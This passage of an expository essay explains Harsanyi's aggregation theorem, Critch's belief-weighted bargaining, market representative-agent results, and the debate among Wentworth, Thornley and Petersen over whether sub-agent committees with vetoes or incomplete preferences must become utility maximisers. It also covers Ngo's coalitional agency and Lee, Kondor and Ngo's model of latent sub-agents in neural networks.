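Economists call the last condition a Pareto condition. When all three hold, the whole's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, with a positive weight for each part. Harsanyi had the members of a society in mind, but Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the preferences can equally represent one individual's competing interests.

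*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum for two people who divide some fruit. The same steps work for an animal with a feeding part and a safety part. Let $f$ and $s$ be the utilities of the feeding part and the safety part, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $W(f,s)$ be the animal's utility for an outcome that gives the two parts utilities $f$ and $s$, with $W(0,0)$ set at 0.

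Compare two bets on a fair coin. One yields $(f,s)$ on heads and $(0,0)$ on tails. The other yields $(f,0)$ on heads and $(0,s)$ on tails. Under either bet, the feeding part has an even chance of $f$ or nothing, and the safety part has an even chance of $s$ or nothing. Both parts are indifferent between the bets, so the whole must be indifferent too. Its expected utilities for the two bets are therefore equal, and after we cancel the halves, this means

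$$W(f,s) = W(f,0) + W(0,s)$$

Next, compare $(f,0)$ for certain with a lottery that yields $(1,0)$ with probability $f$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise. The feeding part is indifferent, because the lottery's expected utility is also $f$. The safety part gets 0 in every case. The whole must be indifferent again, so $W(f,0) = f\,W(1,0)$. The same argument for the safety part gives $W(0,s) = s\,W(0,1)$, and therefore

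$$W(f,s) = W(1,0)\,f + W(0,1)\,s$$

Each part's weight is the whole's utility when that part is completely satisfied and the other is not satisfied at all. The sum comes from expected utility theory, where a lottery's value is already the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. The Pareto condition extends this addition to the parts' utilities.

This derivation assumes that outcomes such as $(f,0)$ are possible. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof without that assumption. If the whole's utility function were anything other than a constant plus a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions, we could shift a little probability between outcomes so that every part's expected utility stayed the same but the whole's changed. The whole would then prefer one lottery to another even though every part was indifferent between them.

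For example, suppose the animal weights its feeding part at 0.6 and its safety part at 0.4:

| Option | Feeding part | Safety part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Graze near cover | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Graze in the open | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The animal grazes near cover, although neither part ranks that option first. If the two weights add up to 1, it would make the same choice with any weight on feeding between 1/3 and 7/11. An observer who saw only this choice could therefore narrow the weight to that range but not determine its exact value.

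The weights also depend on the scale we use for each part's utility. If we double the feeding part's utilities and halve its weight, every choice stays the same. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify where the weights come from or imply that a part with a higher weight matters more.

A weaker Pareto condition requires the whole to be indifferent whenever every part is, but doesn't require it to prefer what they all prefer. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem*, report that the whole's utility is then still a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, but some weights may be negative. Pitis prefers this version because it lets the whole oppose a part with malicious preferences. If everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the whole can choose the one the sociopath likes less.

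Harsanyi assumed that the whole satisfies the axioms and worked out what its utility function must then be. He did not prove that parts with different goals will act as one maximiser. The majority-voting animal has no transitive ranking, so the theorem does not apply to it. A snail that put the slightest reduction in danger ahead of any amount of food would violate the continuity axiom, because even a very high chance of a meal could not make up for a small risk. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends the theorem to cases like the snail's. A sum of the parts' utilities still represents the whole, but each utility may be an array of numbers instead of a single number.

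The Pareto condition can fail as well. Hänni suggests that a human mind probably has some preferences that none of its parts hold. Someone might want to be a consistent person, for instance, although none of her separate desires is about consistency. A weighted sum of those desires would leave this preference out. Pitis adds that a weighted sum can also produce plans that are inconsistent over time if the parts discount the future at different rates.

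### Parts with different beliefs

In the derivation, both parts had to agree that the coin was fair. If the feeding part thought heads had a 90% chance, it would prefer a bet that gave $f$ on heads to one that gave $f$ on tails, while a part with the opposite belief would prefer the reverse. Parts that disagree like this could bet against each other, but a system that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't make use of those bets.

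Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, while Bob believes the opposite. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects

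$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$$

Both therefore prefer the bet. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's share of the weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives her all the cake. If it is below 1/3, the robot always gives it all to Bob, and between those values it splits the cake. At exactly 2/3 the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, and at exactly 1/3 it is indifferent between splitting it and giving it all to Bob, so it still can't favour Alice in one case and Bob in the other.

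Critch derived what the robot must do instead. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy could improve on for one person without making things worse for the other, as each of them judges it. Under such a policy, the robot evaluates Alice's interests using Alice's beliefs and Bob's using Bob's. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that this person had given to what the robot has since observed:

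$$\text{new weight}_i = w_i \times P_i(\text{observations})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights shift to a ratio of 9 to 1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

The shifts build up over time. Suppose one part of a system expects rain on 60% of days and another expects it on 40%. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first part's weight to the second's by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After ten days, seven of them rainy, parts that started with equal weights have a ratio of about 5 to 1. Bayesian reasoners use the same arithmetic to update their confidence in rival hypotheses, but here it changes how much each part's goals count. When the parts share the same beliefs, the ratio stays constant, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as this special case.

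An observer could still fit one utility function to the robot's behaviour. If the observer assumed that the robot considered both colours equally likely, the robot would seem to maximise $0.9\,u_{\text{Alice}} + 0.1\,u_{\text{Bob}}$ when the cake is red and $0.1\,u_{\text{Alice}} + 0.9\,u_{\text{Bob}}$ when it is green. The observer would conclude that the cake's colour affects how much the robot cares about each person, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. The inferred utility function would represent Alice and Bob's disagreement about facts as a preference.

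Whether a system should settle such bets is also debatable. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If the two colours are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from splitting the cake. Greaves notes that some critics of Harsanyi reject the Pareto condition for this reason, arguing that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs don't. Pitis observes that the bet is bad for the group if the system acting for it knows more than its members do.

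Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Parts of one brain often don't know each other's beliefs, and they might stop disagreeing if they could share their evidence. He also lists honesty as an unsolved problem, because people who know how the robot will use their beliefs and utilities may gain by misreporting them.

### When does a market have a representative agent?

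In a market, each buyer's money acts much like a weight, and it can shift even if nobody disagrees. The two sub-agents in the earlier example have separate budgets, and one buys only the first good while the other buys only the second. When they had 4 coins each, their purchases fitted a single utility function.

Now suppose the sub-agent that buys the first good gets 2 of the 8 coins at prices $(1,2)$ and 6 at prices $(2,1)$, and the other sub-agent gets the rest. Together they buy $(2,3)$ and then $(3,2)$. The inconsistent system in the earlier example made the same purchases, which violate GARP. Neither sub-agent has made a mistake or changed its goal, and the only difference is how they divide the money.

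The economist William Gorman worked out in 1953 when the division of money makes no difference. Each person's purchases at prices $p$ must have the form

$$x_i = a_i(p) + b(p)\,m_i$$

where $m_i$ is that person's money. People may differ in $a_i$, but $b$ must be the same for everyone, so that an extra coin leads to the same extra purchases whoever receives it. When we add up everyone's purchases, only the total amount of money matters, and a representative agent with that total would buy the same goods. The condition is very demanding. It rules out a market in which poor households spend more of an extra coin on food than rich ones do, and the two sub-agents violate it completely, because they spend an extra coin on different goods.

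A representative agent can also exist under a weaker condition on tastes if everyone's share of the money stays fixed. Edmund Eisenberg proved this in 1961 for people who, given more to spend, would buy more of everything in the same proportions. The representative agent maximises the product of the individuals' utilities, each raised to the power of that person's share. With equal shares, the two sub-agents together maximise $x^{1/2}y^{1/2}$, which ranks bundles in the same order as the product function that fitted their purchases.

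In real markets, prices change people's shares, because people earn money by selling what they own. A rise in the price of wheat makes farmers richer and bakers poorer. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand in such markets, which is the total amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If everyone has well-behaved preferences and spends all their money, excess demand changes without sudden jumps as prices change, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero.

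The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that consistent choice by individuals implies very little about a market's excess demand. If a pattern of excess demand varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero across all goods, then some market of consistent maximisers would produce it, except perhaps at prices very close to zero. This includes patterns that no single maximiser could produce. The theorem doesn't show how often real markets behave unlike a single maximiser, since the market that produces a given pattern may need an unusual mix of tastes and possessions. But an economist can't infer that a market has a representative agent just because everyone in it maximises utility. One alternative is to treat a market as a committee with path dependence, in which any trader can refuse a trade.

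### Fair shares and honest reports

The usual view, from Harsanyi, is that a coalition of utility maximisers should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this approach is too inflexible and gives members reasons to lie and to break agreements.

He imagined that Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If Alice gets a share $x$ of one cake and her weight is $w$, the weighted sum is

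$$w\,x + (1-w)(1-x)$$

The coalition gives all the cake to Alice if $w$ is above 1/2 and to Bob if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every division has the same value, so the coalition has no reason to split the cake evenly, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give all the cake to one person. Alice and Bob therefore can't make it value a fair split for its own sake.

Alice and Bob could agree to toss a coin for the whole cake. But if their coalition considers "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" equally good, the independence axiom requires it to consider the coin toss exactly as good as either, so a coalition that strictly preferred the toss would violate the axiom. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list the economist Peter Diamond (1967) among those who have objected to independence in this setting. Ngo adds the practical worry that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out.

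One reply is that people with these utilities shouldn't care about an even split. If someone's utility is proportional to cake, a 50% chance of a whole cake is worth as much to them as half a cake. If Alice and Bob don't yet know which of them will be easier to supply with cake, they should agree to give it all to that person. The coalition can then make more cake in total, so each of them expects slightly more than they would get from an even split. People who prefer half a cake to a 50% chance of a whole one have diminishing returns, which a weighted sum can account for. With Critch's numbers, splitting the cake yields a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person yields 30.

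This reply seems right for parts that keep their agreements and report their utilities truthfully. Ngo accepted it for such parts, but argued that the trouble returns as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. In his example, each person in the bargaining has a reason to overstate how hard it is to supply them with cake, presumably because someone who expects to get less cake can hold out for a higher weight. The grazing animal's feeding part could also gain by misreporting. If it reported that grazing near cover was worth only 0.4 to it instead of 0.6, the total for that option would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. The animal would then graze in the open, and the feeding part would get 1 instead of 0.6.

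Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which the parts agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of on a utility function. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. His simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, since the other person will take the better one. This rule protects an honest cutter, but it does not always reward honesty. If Alice is cutting and knows that Bob cares only about the strawberry on top, she can cut him a small piece that contains it and keep the rest.

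For larger systems, Ngo suggested different procedures for different tasks. The parts could combine their predictions in a prediction market, where those that predict well gain influence. They could bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value. Ngo took Critch's result as evidence that parts would agree to something like the prediction market, because accurate predictions also earn influence in that result. He called the proposal vague and tentative. No theorem yet shows that bargaining parts would settle on these procedures.

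A system whose parts vote on what to do might not behave as if it maximised a utility function. If the parts vote by random ballot, where each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the system could choose A over B one day and B over A the next, even though no part's preferences had changed. Ngo hoped that an observer could still treat the outcome of the voting as the system's goals, but these would be goals in a looser sense than a utility function provides.

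Whether a system's parts would lie depends on what they can do. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumed that goals act as sub-agents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He thought this plausible for sub-agents that correspond to broad worldviews, and less plausible for simpler ones. A firm's departments can exaggerate their needs, but the snail's feeding circuit can't foresee the effects of a false signal, so a rule that rewards lying wouldn't harm it.

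### Parts as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents each part to be combined by a probability distribution over outcomes. A part's utility for an outcome $o$ is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome, $\log P_i(o)$, so it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. The paper uses this function because developers usually train neural networks, including language models, to maximise the log-probability of their training data.

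The whole is also a distribution, which the researchers form by taking a weighted geometric mean of the parts:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 as well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The whole applies softmax to these sums, as the circuit of Rossi and colleagues did to its bids, so it is more likely to choose outcomes with higher sums but does not always choose the highest. It maximises the expected weighted sum plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

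Lee and colleagues say that a part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own. Suppose hunger would have the animal rest 90% of the time, graze 9% and move on 1%. Curiosity also favours resting 90% of the time, but would graze 1% of the time and move on 9%. With equal weights, the geometric mean for resting is 0.9, and for each of the other two options it is $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.01} = 0.03$. These add up to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96 to get the whole's probabilities:

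| Distribution | Rest | Graze | Move on | Hunger's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Geometric mean | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |
| Plain average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |

Hunger gains under the geometric mean, and by symmetry so does curiosity, but both lose under the plain average. Each part strongly opposes the other's second choice, so the geometric mean makes both second choices less likely. Most of the probability they lose goes to the option both parts like.

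Lee and colleagues prove that averaging the parts' distributions, with or without weights, can never make some parts better off without making others worse off. A part's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the average, minus a non-negative penalty for the difference between the two distributions. The average has at least as much entropy as the parts' distributions have on average. The weighted average of the parts' gains therefore can't be positive, so if one part gains, another must lose.

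With only two outcomes, A and B, two parts that disagree can't both gain even from the geometric mean. The whole's probability of A lies between theirs. The part that gives A the lower probability therefore gains only if it considers A more likely than B, and the other part gains only if it considers B more likely. Both conditions can't hold, because the second part gives A a higher probability than the first does. With three or more outcomes, every part can gain, but this isn't guaranteed. Lee and colleagues also prove that some groups contain at least one part that loses no matter which positive weights the whole uses.

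Any part is itself the geometric mean of smaller parts, and Lee and colleagues show that a part can gain from joining a larger whole while one of these smaller parts loses. They also prove that anyone can split a distribution into any number of different parts. Finding several parts that fit a network's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the network contains them, and the researchers say that their parts need not match any identifiable mechanism.

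Their definition of gain depends on two assumptions. The first is that a part's utilities are the logarithms of its own probabilities. This puts all the parts on a common scale, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply, but a part may rarely produce an outcome for reasons other than disliking it. The second is that if a part stayed outside the group, outcomes would occur with exactly its own probabilities. A part on its own therefore acts at random, even though it would do better by always choosing its favourite outcome. If hunger always rested, its utility would be $\log 0.9$, or about −0.105, which is better than the −0.318 it gets from joining curiosity. Hunger gains by joining only because the combination acts less randomly than hunger does alone.

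Lee and colleagues' definition compares a part's result in the group with getting its own way, whereas bargainers usually compare a deal with having no deal. Alice and Bob share a cake because each might otherwise get none, and a part that shares a body with its rivals is in much the same position. Hunger could lose by Lee and colleagues' definition and still do better in the group than it would if it constantly fought curiosity for control of the legs.

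## What happens when any part can veto a change?

Each trader in a market can refuse any exchange that would leave her worse off, a veto that hunger and curiosity lack when they share one body. *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI researcher John Wentworth, generalises this veto to a committee that changes what it has only if no member objects. Wentworth argued that such a committee can't fall for a money pump, although no utility function describes its choices. In 2023 he argued instead that the members would gain by giving up some of their vetoes, which would make the committee a utility maximiser.

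### A committee that keeps what it has

Wentworth's example is a committee of two that shares a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is included. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But the first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the second vetoes swapping mushroom for pepperoni, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

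This differs from indifference, because an indifferent chooser would switch for any small bonus. Suppose both members like olives a little. The committee will then swap pepperoni for pepperoni with olives. But if it has mushroom, it will refuse to swap it for either pizza, because the second member cares more about mushrooms than olives. No utility function fits these choices. If options that the committee won't swap in either direction have equal utility, mushroom must have the same utility as both pepperoni and pepperoni with olives. Those two pizzas would then have equal utility, although the committee prefers the one with olives.

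The committee is still safe from money pumps. It accepts a swap only if no member loses and at least one gains, so no series of swaps can leave it worse off by its own preferences. The sum of the members' utilities rises with every swap the committee accepts, but it doesn't show which swaps the committee will refuse. Wentworth calls a function like this a weak utility function.

### How many members does the committee need?

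Wentworth also argued the converse, that if a system chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes would make the same choices. To build one, we can list every complete ranking that respects the system's preferences and appoint one member for each. If the system prefers B to A, all the members agree, and the committee swaps A for B. If the system leaves A and B unranked, at least one member ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, so a member vetoes the swap in either direction.

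Usually far fewer members are enough, and the smallest sufficient number is called the order dimension of the preferences. Each option can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are the members' utilities for it. The system prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high on every coordinate and higher on at least one. The original four pizzas need two coordinates: plain is (0,0), pepperoni is (1,0), mushroom is (0,1) and a pizza with both is (1,1). A complete ranking without ties has an order dimension of 1, so it needs only one member, whose utilities form an ordinary utility function for the whole system.

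Adding a topping can add a member. Suppose a system chooses among pizzas with any combination of pepperoni, mushroom and onion, and that it always accepts an extra topping but never gives one up. When it has onion alone, some member must veto a swap for pepperoni and mushroom. When it has mushroom alone, some member must veto a swap for pepperoni and onion. If one member did both, it would have to rank

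- onion above pepperoni and mushroom,
- pepperoni and mushroom at least as high as mushroom,
- mushroom above pepperoni and onion, and
- pepperoni and onion at least as high as onion.

Onion would then rank above itself. The same argument applies to any two of the three toppings, so the system needs three members. A system with infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

### Hidden state and the division of wealth

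A committee with vetoes is path-dependent, since it ends up with whichever of pepperoni or mushroom it got first. An observer who can see the pizza can predict the committee's next choice, but in other systems the visible state is not enough. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The traveller's past acts as a hidden state, an internal variable that affects choices but can't be seen from outside. To model it, we can split New York into two states, "New York from DC" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between them, so he leaves them unranked, and the committee model applies to the enlarged list of states.

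In a market, the hidden state is the division of wealth. Suppose Ann stores wheat worth 10 coins and Ben stores barley worth 10 coins. In one case, the price of wheat doubles, Ann sells hers to outsiders, and the price falls back. In the other, the same happens with barley, and Ben sells his. Either way, prices end where they began and the pair's total wealth is 30 coins. But if Ann buys only apples and Ben buys only bread, the pair will spend 20 coins on apples in the first case and 10 in the second.

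An observer who knew only the prices and the total would think the pair's tastes depended on the weather or the date. Yet the pair can't prefer one division of wealth to the other, because Ann would veto a move away from the first and Ben would veto a move away from the second. Wentworth concluded that a market can lack a utility function even when nobody can make an easy profit from it. Ann and Ben's market doesn't meet Gorman's condition for a representative agent.

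### Does the committee model fit too much?

Wentworth extended the argument to people. Human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, so he suggested that it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. He also bet that a complete map of someone's brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other.

One reader worried that if almost any system counts as a committee, we learn little by calling a system one. The reader added that people who say the mind contains sub-agents usually mean more than that its preferences are incomplete and free of cycles. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is a serious constraint. He compared it to the way that moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy by every route, so nobody can gain energy by moving it around a loop. Most imaginable fields lack this property.

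Counting the possible patterns of swaps supports his reply. For each pair of options, a system might swap the first for the second, swap the second for the first, or refuse both swaps. With three options, 25 of the 27 possible patterns have no cycle, but with ten options, only about one in 700 has none.

But the constraint disappears if an observer can invent hidden states freely. Suppose a shopper keeps paying to swap barley for rye, rye for oats and oats for barley. An observer could record "barley on the first lap" and "barley on the second lap" as different states, which would remove the cycle even though the shopper keeps losing money. Redescribing Jack's options removed his cycle in the same way. The committee model rules out any behaviour only if the hidden states correspond to real variables, as the division of wealth does.

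The theorem also doesn't identify the members. The pizza committee would make the same choices if each member mildly liked the other's topping, or if a third member copied the first. Wentworth's case for real sub-agents in the brain therefore rests on a separate conjecture about evolution. He reasoned that evolution could improve sub-agents more easily than other kinds of system, because rearranging sub-agents always produces another system without cycles, whereas most changes to other kinds of system would make them wasteful. The snail's withdrawal circuit doesn't clearly support this conjecture, because a fixed one-way connection can also avoid cycles.

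### Why the members might give up their vetoes

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded Wentworth that the committee does waste something. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell explained the argument with a new pizza example, in which they are the two members:

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
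| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone offers John and David a few randomly chosen pizzas, one at a time, in exchange for whatever pizza they have. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. They can therefore miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni that would leave both better off.

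Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer arises. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and receive at most one offer. There is a 0.2 chance that they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and a 0.4 chance that they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Otherwise they get no offer.

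| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both always consent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| John always consents, David half the time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

If both always consent, John gets the whole benefit, and David would lose if pepperoni offers were any more common. If David consents only half the time, each of them gains 0.2. John's consent moves 0.2 of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's moves 0.2 from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays the same, so the contract replaces a 0.2 chance of mushroom with a 0.2 chance of pepperoni. David and John only need to agree that pepperoni is better than mushroom, without weighing one member's loss against the other's gain.

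Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but leaves a third option, C (anchovy), unranked against both. A designer can always improve such preferences by letting the system swap A for C with one probability and C for B with another. The designer sets one of these probabilities to 1 and adjusts the other until the chance of ending with C is the same as before.

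Preferences that are not strongly incomplete already fit a utility function. Suppose a system has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. It must then have no preference between X and Z, since otherwise Y would be unranked against two options that the system does rank, which would make the preferences strongly incomplete. The options therefore fall into groups, and the system has preferences only between options from different groups. If one member of a group ranks above an option in another group, every other member does too. Otherwise some member would rank below that option, and therefore below the first member, but the system has no preferences inside a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives a utility function.

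In the original version of the contract, David draws a random number once, when he and John sign. In our example, he has a 50% chance of permanently giving up his veto over pepperoni. If he gives it up, the pair ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but we can assign them the same utility, between those of mushroom and sausage. Either way, a utility function fits the pair's later choices, as long as we allow a utility maximiser to refuse swaps between options of equal utility.

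Wentworth and Lorell concluded that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because any system that has them can gain by completing them. They also drew a lesson for economists who deny that markets have representative agents. If traders are missing such gains, someone could earn a living by arranging the contracts and taking a share. The main practical difficulty would be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people could understand.

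### What could stop them from signing?

The deal requires David and John to have similar beliefs about which offers will arise. If David thinks the chance of the anchovy offer is only 0.05, he expects to gain 0.1 from John's consent and to lose 0.2 from his own, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might then make the deal acceptable, much as Alice and Bob could bet on the colour of their cake.

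The contract must also bind them, because once they have anchovy, David has what he wants and would do better to break the agreement and veto pepperoni. People can enforce a contract in court, but parts of a mind such as hunger and curiosity can't. In an animal, natural selection could set the connections between parts so that one can't veto the other in certain situations, but that arrangement would come from evolution rather than from an agreement between the parts.

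It is also odd that David and John plan for a whole series of offers when they sign the contract, but consider only whether the new pizza is better than the old one when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and point out that it makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. If the members themselves looked ahead, they would also value pizzas for what they could get in exchange. Mushroom would become valuable if many vegetarians wanted to swap sausage pizzas for it, and would lose that value as time ran out. The contract would then have to include a policy that covers such changes.

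Readers raised further difficulties in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*. Making contracts takes resources, and two people with private information can fail to agree even when a deal would help both. Some changes are irreversible. Suppose two people are stranded on an island, and a boat may come that can save only one. Neither will agree to give the other the place, and no later trade could compensate the one left behind.

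Another reader noted that a randomised contract can still miss gains. In our example, if the offers of anchovy and pepperoni did arrive one after the other, David would block the second offer half the time. Wentworth answered that the contract only has to show that an improvement exists, and that a better contract may exist. The existence of an improvement is enough to show that the veto committee wastes opportunities, but not to predict which utility function the members would settle on.

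### Thornley's rule

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is part of a wider dispute about whether a system must maximise utility to avoid harming itself. Decision theorists call a choice dominated if another available option is better in some respect the chooser cares about and worse in none. AI researchers had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices.

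Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and doesn't mention dominated choices. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but those for the other three rely on completeness. His case for all four axioms therefore depends on whether a money pump can exploit incomplete preferences.

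Thornley's example is someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when an extra dollar comes with the egg. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Wentworth's committee avoids this by refusing the first swap. But the same caution can also cost the committee a dollar. If it starts with only the egg, and could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar, it will refuse the first swap. David and John make the same mistake when they refuse to go through anchovy.

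Thornley proposed that an agent should remember the options it has turned down and never choose one that is worse than any of them. The woman can still swap the egg and dollar for the album, but she must then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar she turned down. She leaves the egg and the album unranked, so keeping the album doesn't go against her preferences.

Thornley showed that the rule never forces a chooser to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade some option B because she had turned down a better option A, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. Everything available at the second step would then be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and taken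 A at the first step.

In his reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley extended the rule to cover future options. A chooser should reject any series of trades if another available series leads to something she prefers, and can choose freely among the rest. If David and John know they can later swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule only forbids ending with mushroom. They must take the anchovy but can then keep it or swap it, so they avoid the dominated outcome without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

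Thornley's rule suits a single chooser better than a committee. If David can still veto pepperoni, John should expect to end up with anchovy, which he likes less than mushroom, so he won't agree to the first swap without some assurance about the second. A committee that followed the rule would need something like the binding contract that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Gustafsson objects that the rule gives the wrong weight to the past. When the woman has the album and can swap it for the egg alone, she can no longer get the egg and dollar, and neither remaining option is better than the other. He argues that what she could have chosen earlier gives her no reason to refuse now. Thornley replies that her past acts only as a tiebreaker. Someone with cyclic preferences who sticks to a plan to avoid a money pump must at some point choose what she likes less, but someone with incomplete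 preferences never has to. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but an observer modelling an actual system needs to know whether it could follow the rule, and his objection doesn't rule that out for a system with enough memory.

### What if the future is uncertain?

Wentworth replied that real systems rarely know which trades are coming. When David and John are offered anchovy, they don't know whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley answered that they can treat the swap as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, and they would accept it with probability $p$, taking the anchovy gives them a $0.5p$ chance of ending up with pepperoni and a $1 - 0.5p$ chance of ending up with anchovy. They can compare this lottery with mushroom, and if they leave the two unranked, neither choice is dominated.

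Another participant disagreed, because taking the anchovy sometimes leads to something better than mushroom and never to anything worse. Thornley's response was that a system that always reasoned this way would have cyclic preferences. Take the egg and the album again, and toss a fair coin:

1. The album beats a bet that pays the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The album is better on heads, and the two are unranked on tails.
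2. That bet beats the egg, because the two are unranked on heads and the bet is better on tails.
3. The egg beats a bet that pays the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
4. That second bet beats the album.

Such a system therefore can't safely use the principle to avoid exploitation. A weaker principle doesn't have this problem. It only requires the system to prefer one lottery to another when the first gives an outcome at least as good in every case and better in some. Unranked outcomes don't count as equally good.

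Thornley also argued that short-sighted systems face no pressure to complete their preferences, because they don't notice the gains they miss. A far-sighted designer would notice, but might not be able to help. Suppose a short-sighted system must choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, taking the album would lead to an offer of the egg and a dollar, and half the time, taking the egg would lead to an offer of the album and a dollar. If the system takes the egg with probability $p$, it misses the better version of what it took with probability

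$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

A designer who fixes the system's preference between the egg and the album only changes $p$, so the chance of a missed gain stays at 50%. Wentworth pointed out that in examples like this one, the system never does better by leaving its preferences incomplete. He suspected that these examples depend on small sets of choices in which most trades can't happen, and that completing preferences would usually help in a world with more trades.

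### Do incomplete preferences survive?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proved theorems that support Thornley's side of the dispute. He proposed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the system discards any remaining plan that is worse than another, as well as any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may follow any of the rest, unless an earlier plan was better. Petersen proved that a system that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the outcomes are uncertain. The proof doesn't depend on how many choices the system faces, so it also answers Wentworth's doubts about small examples.

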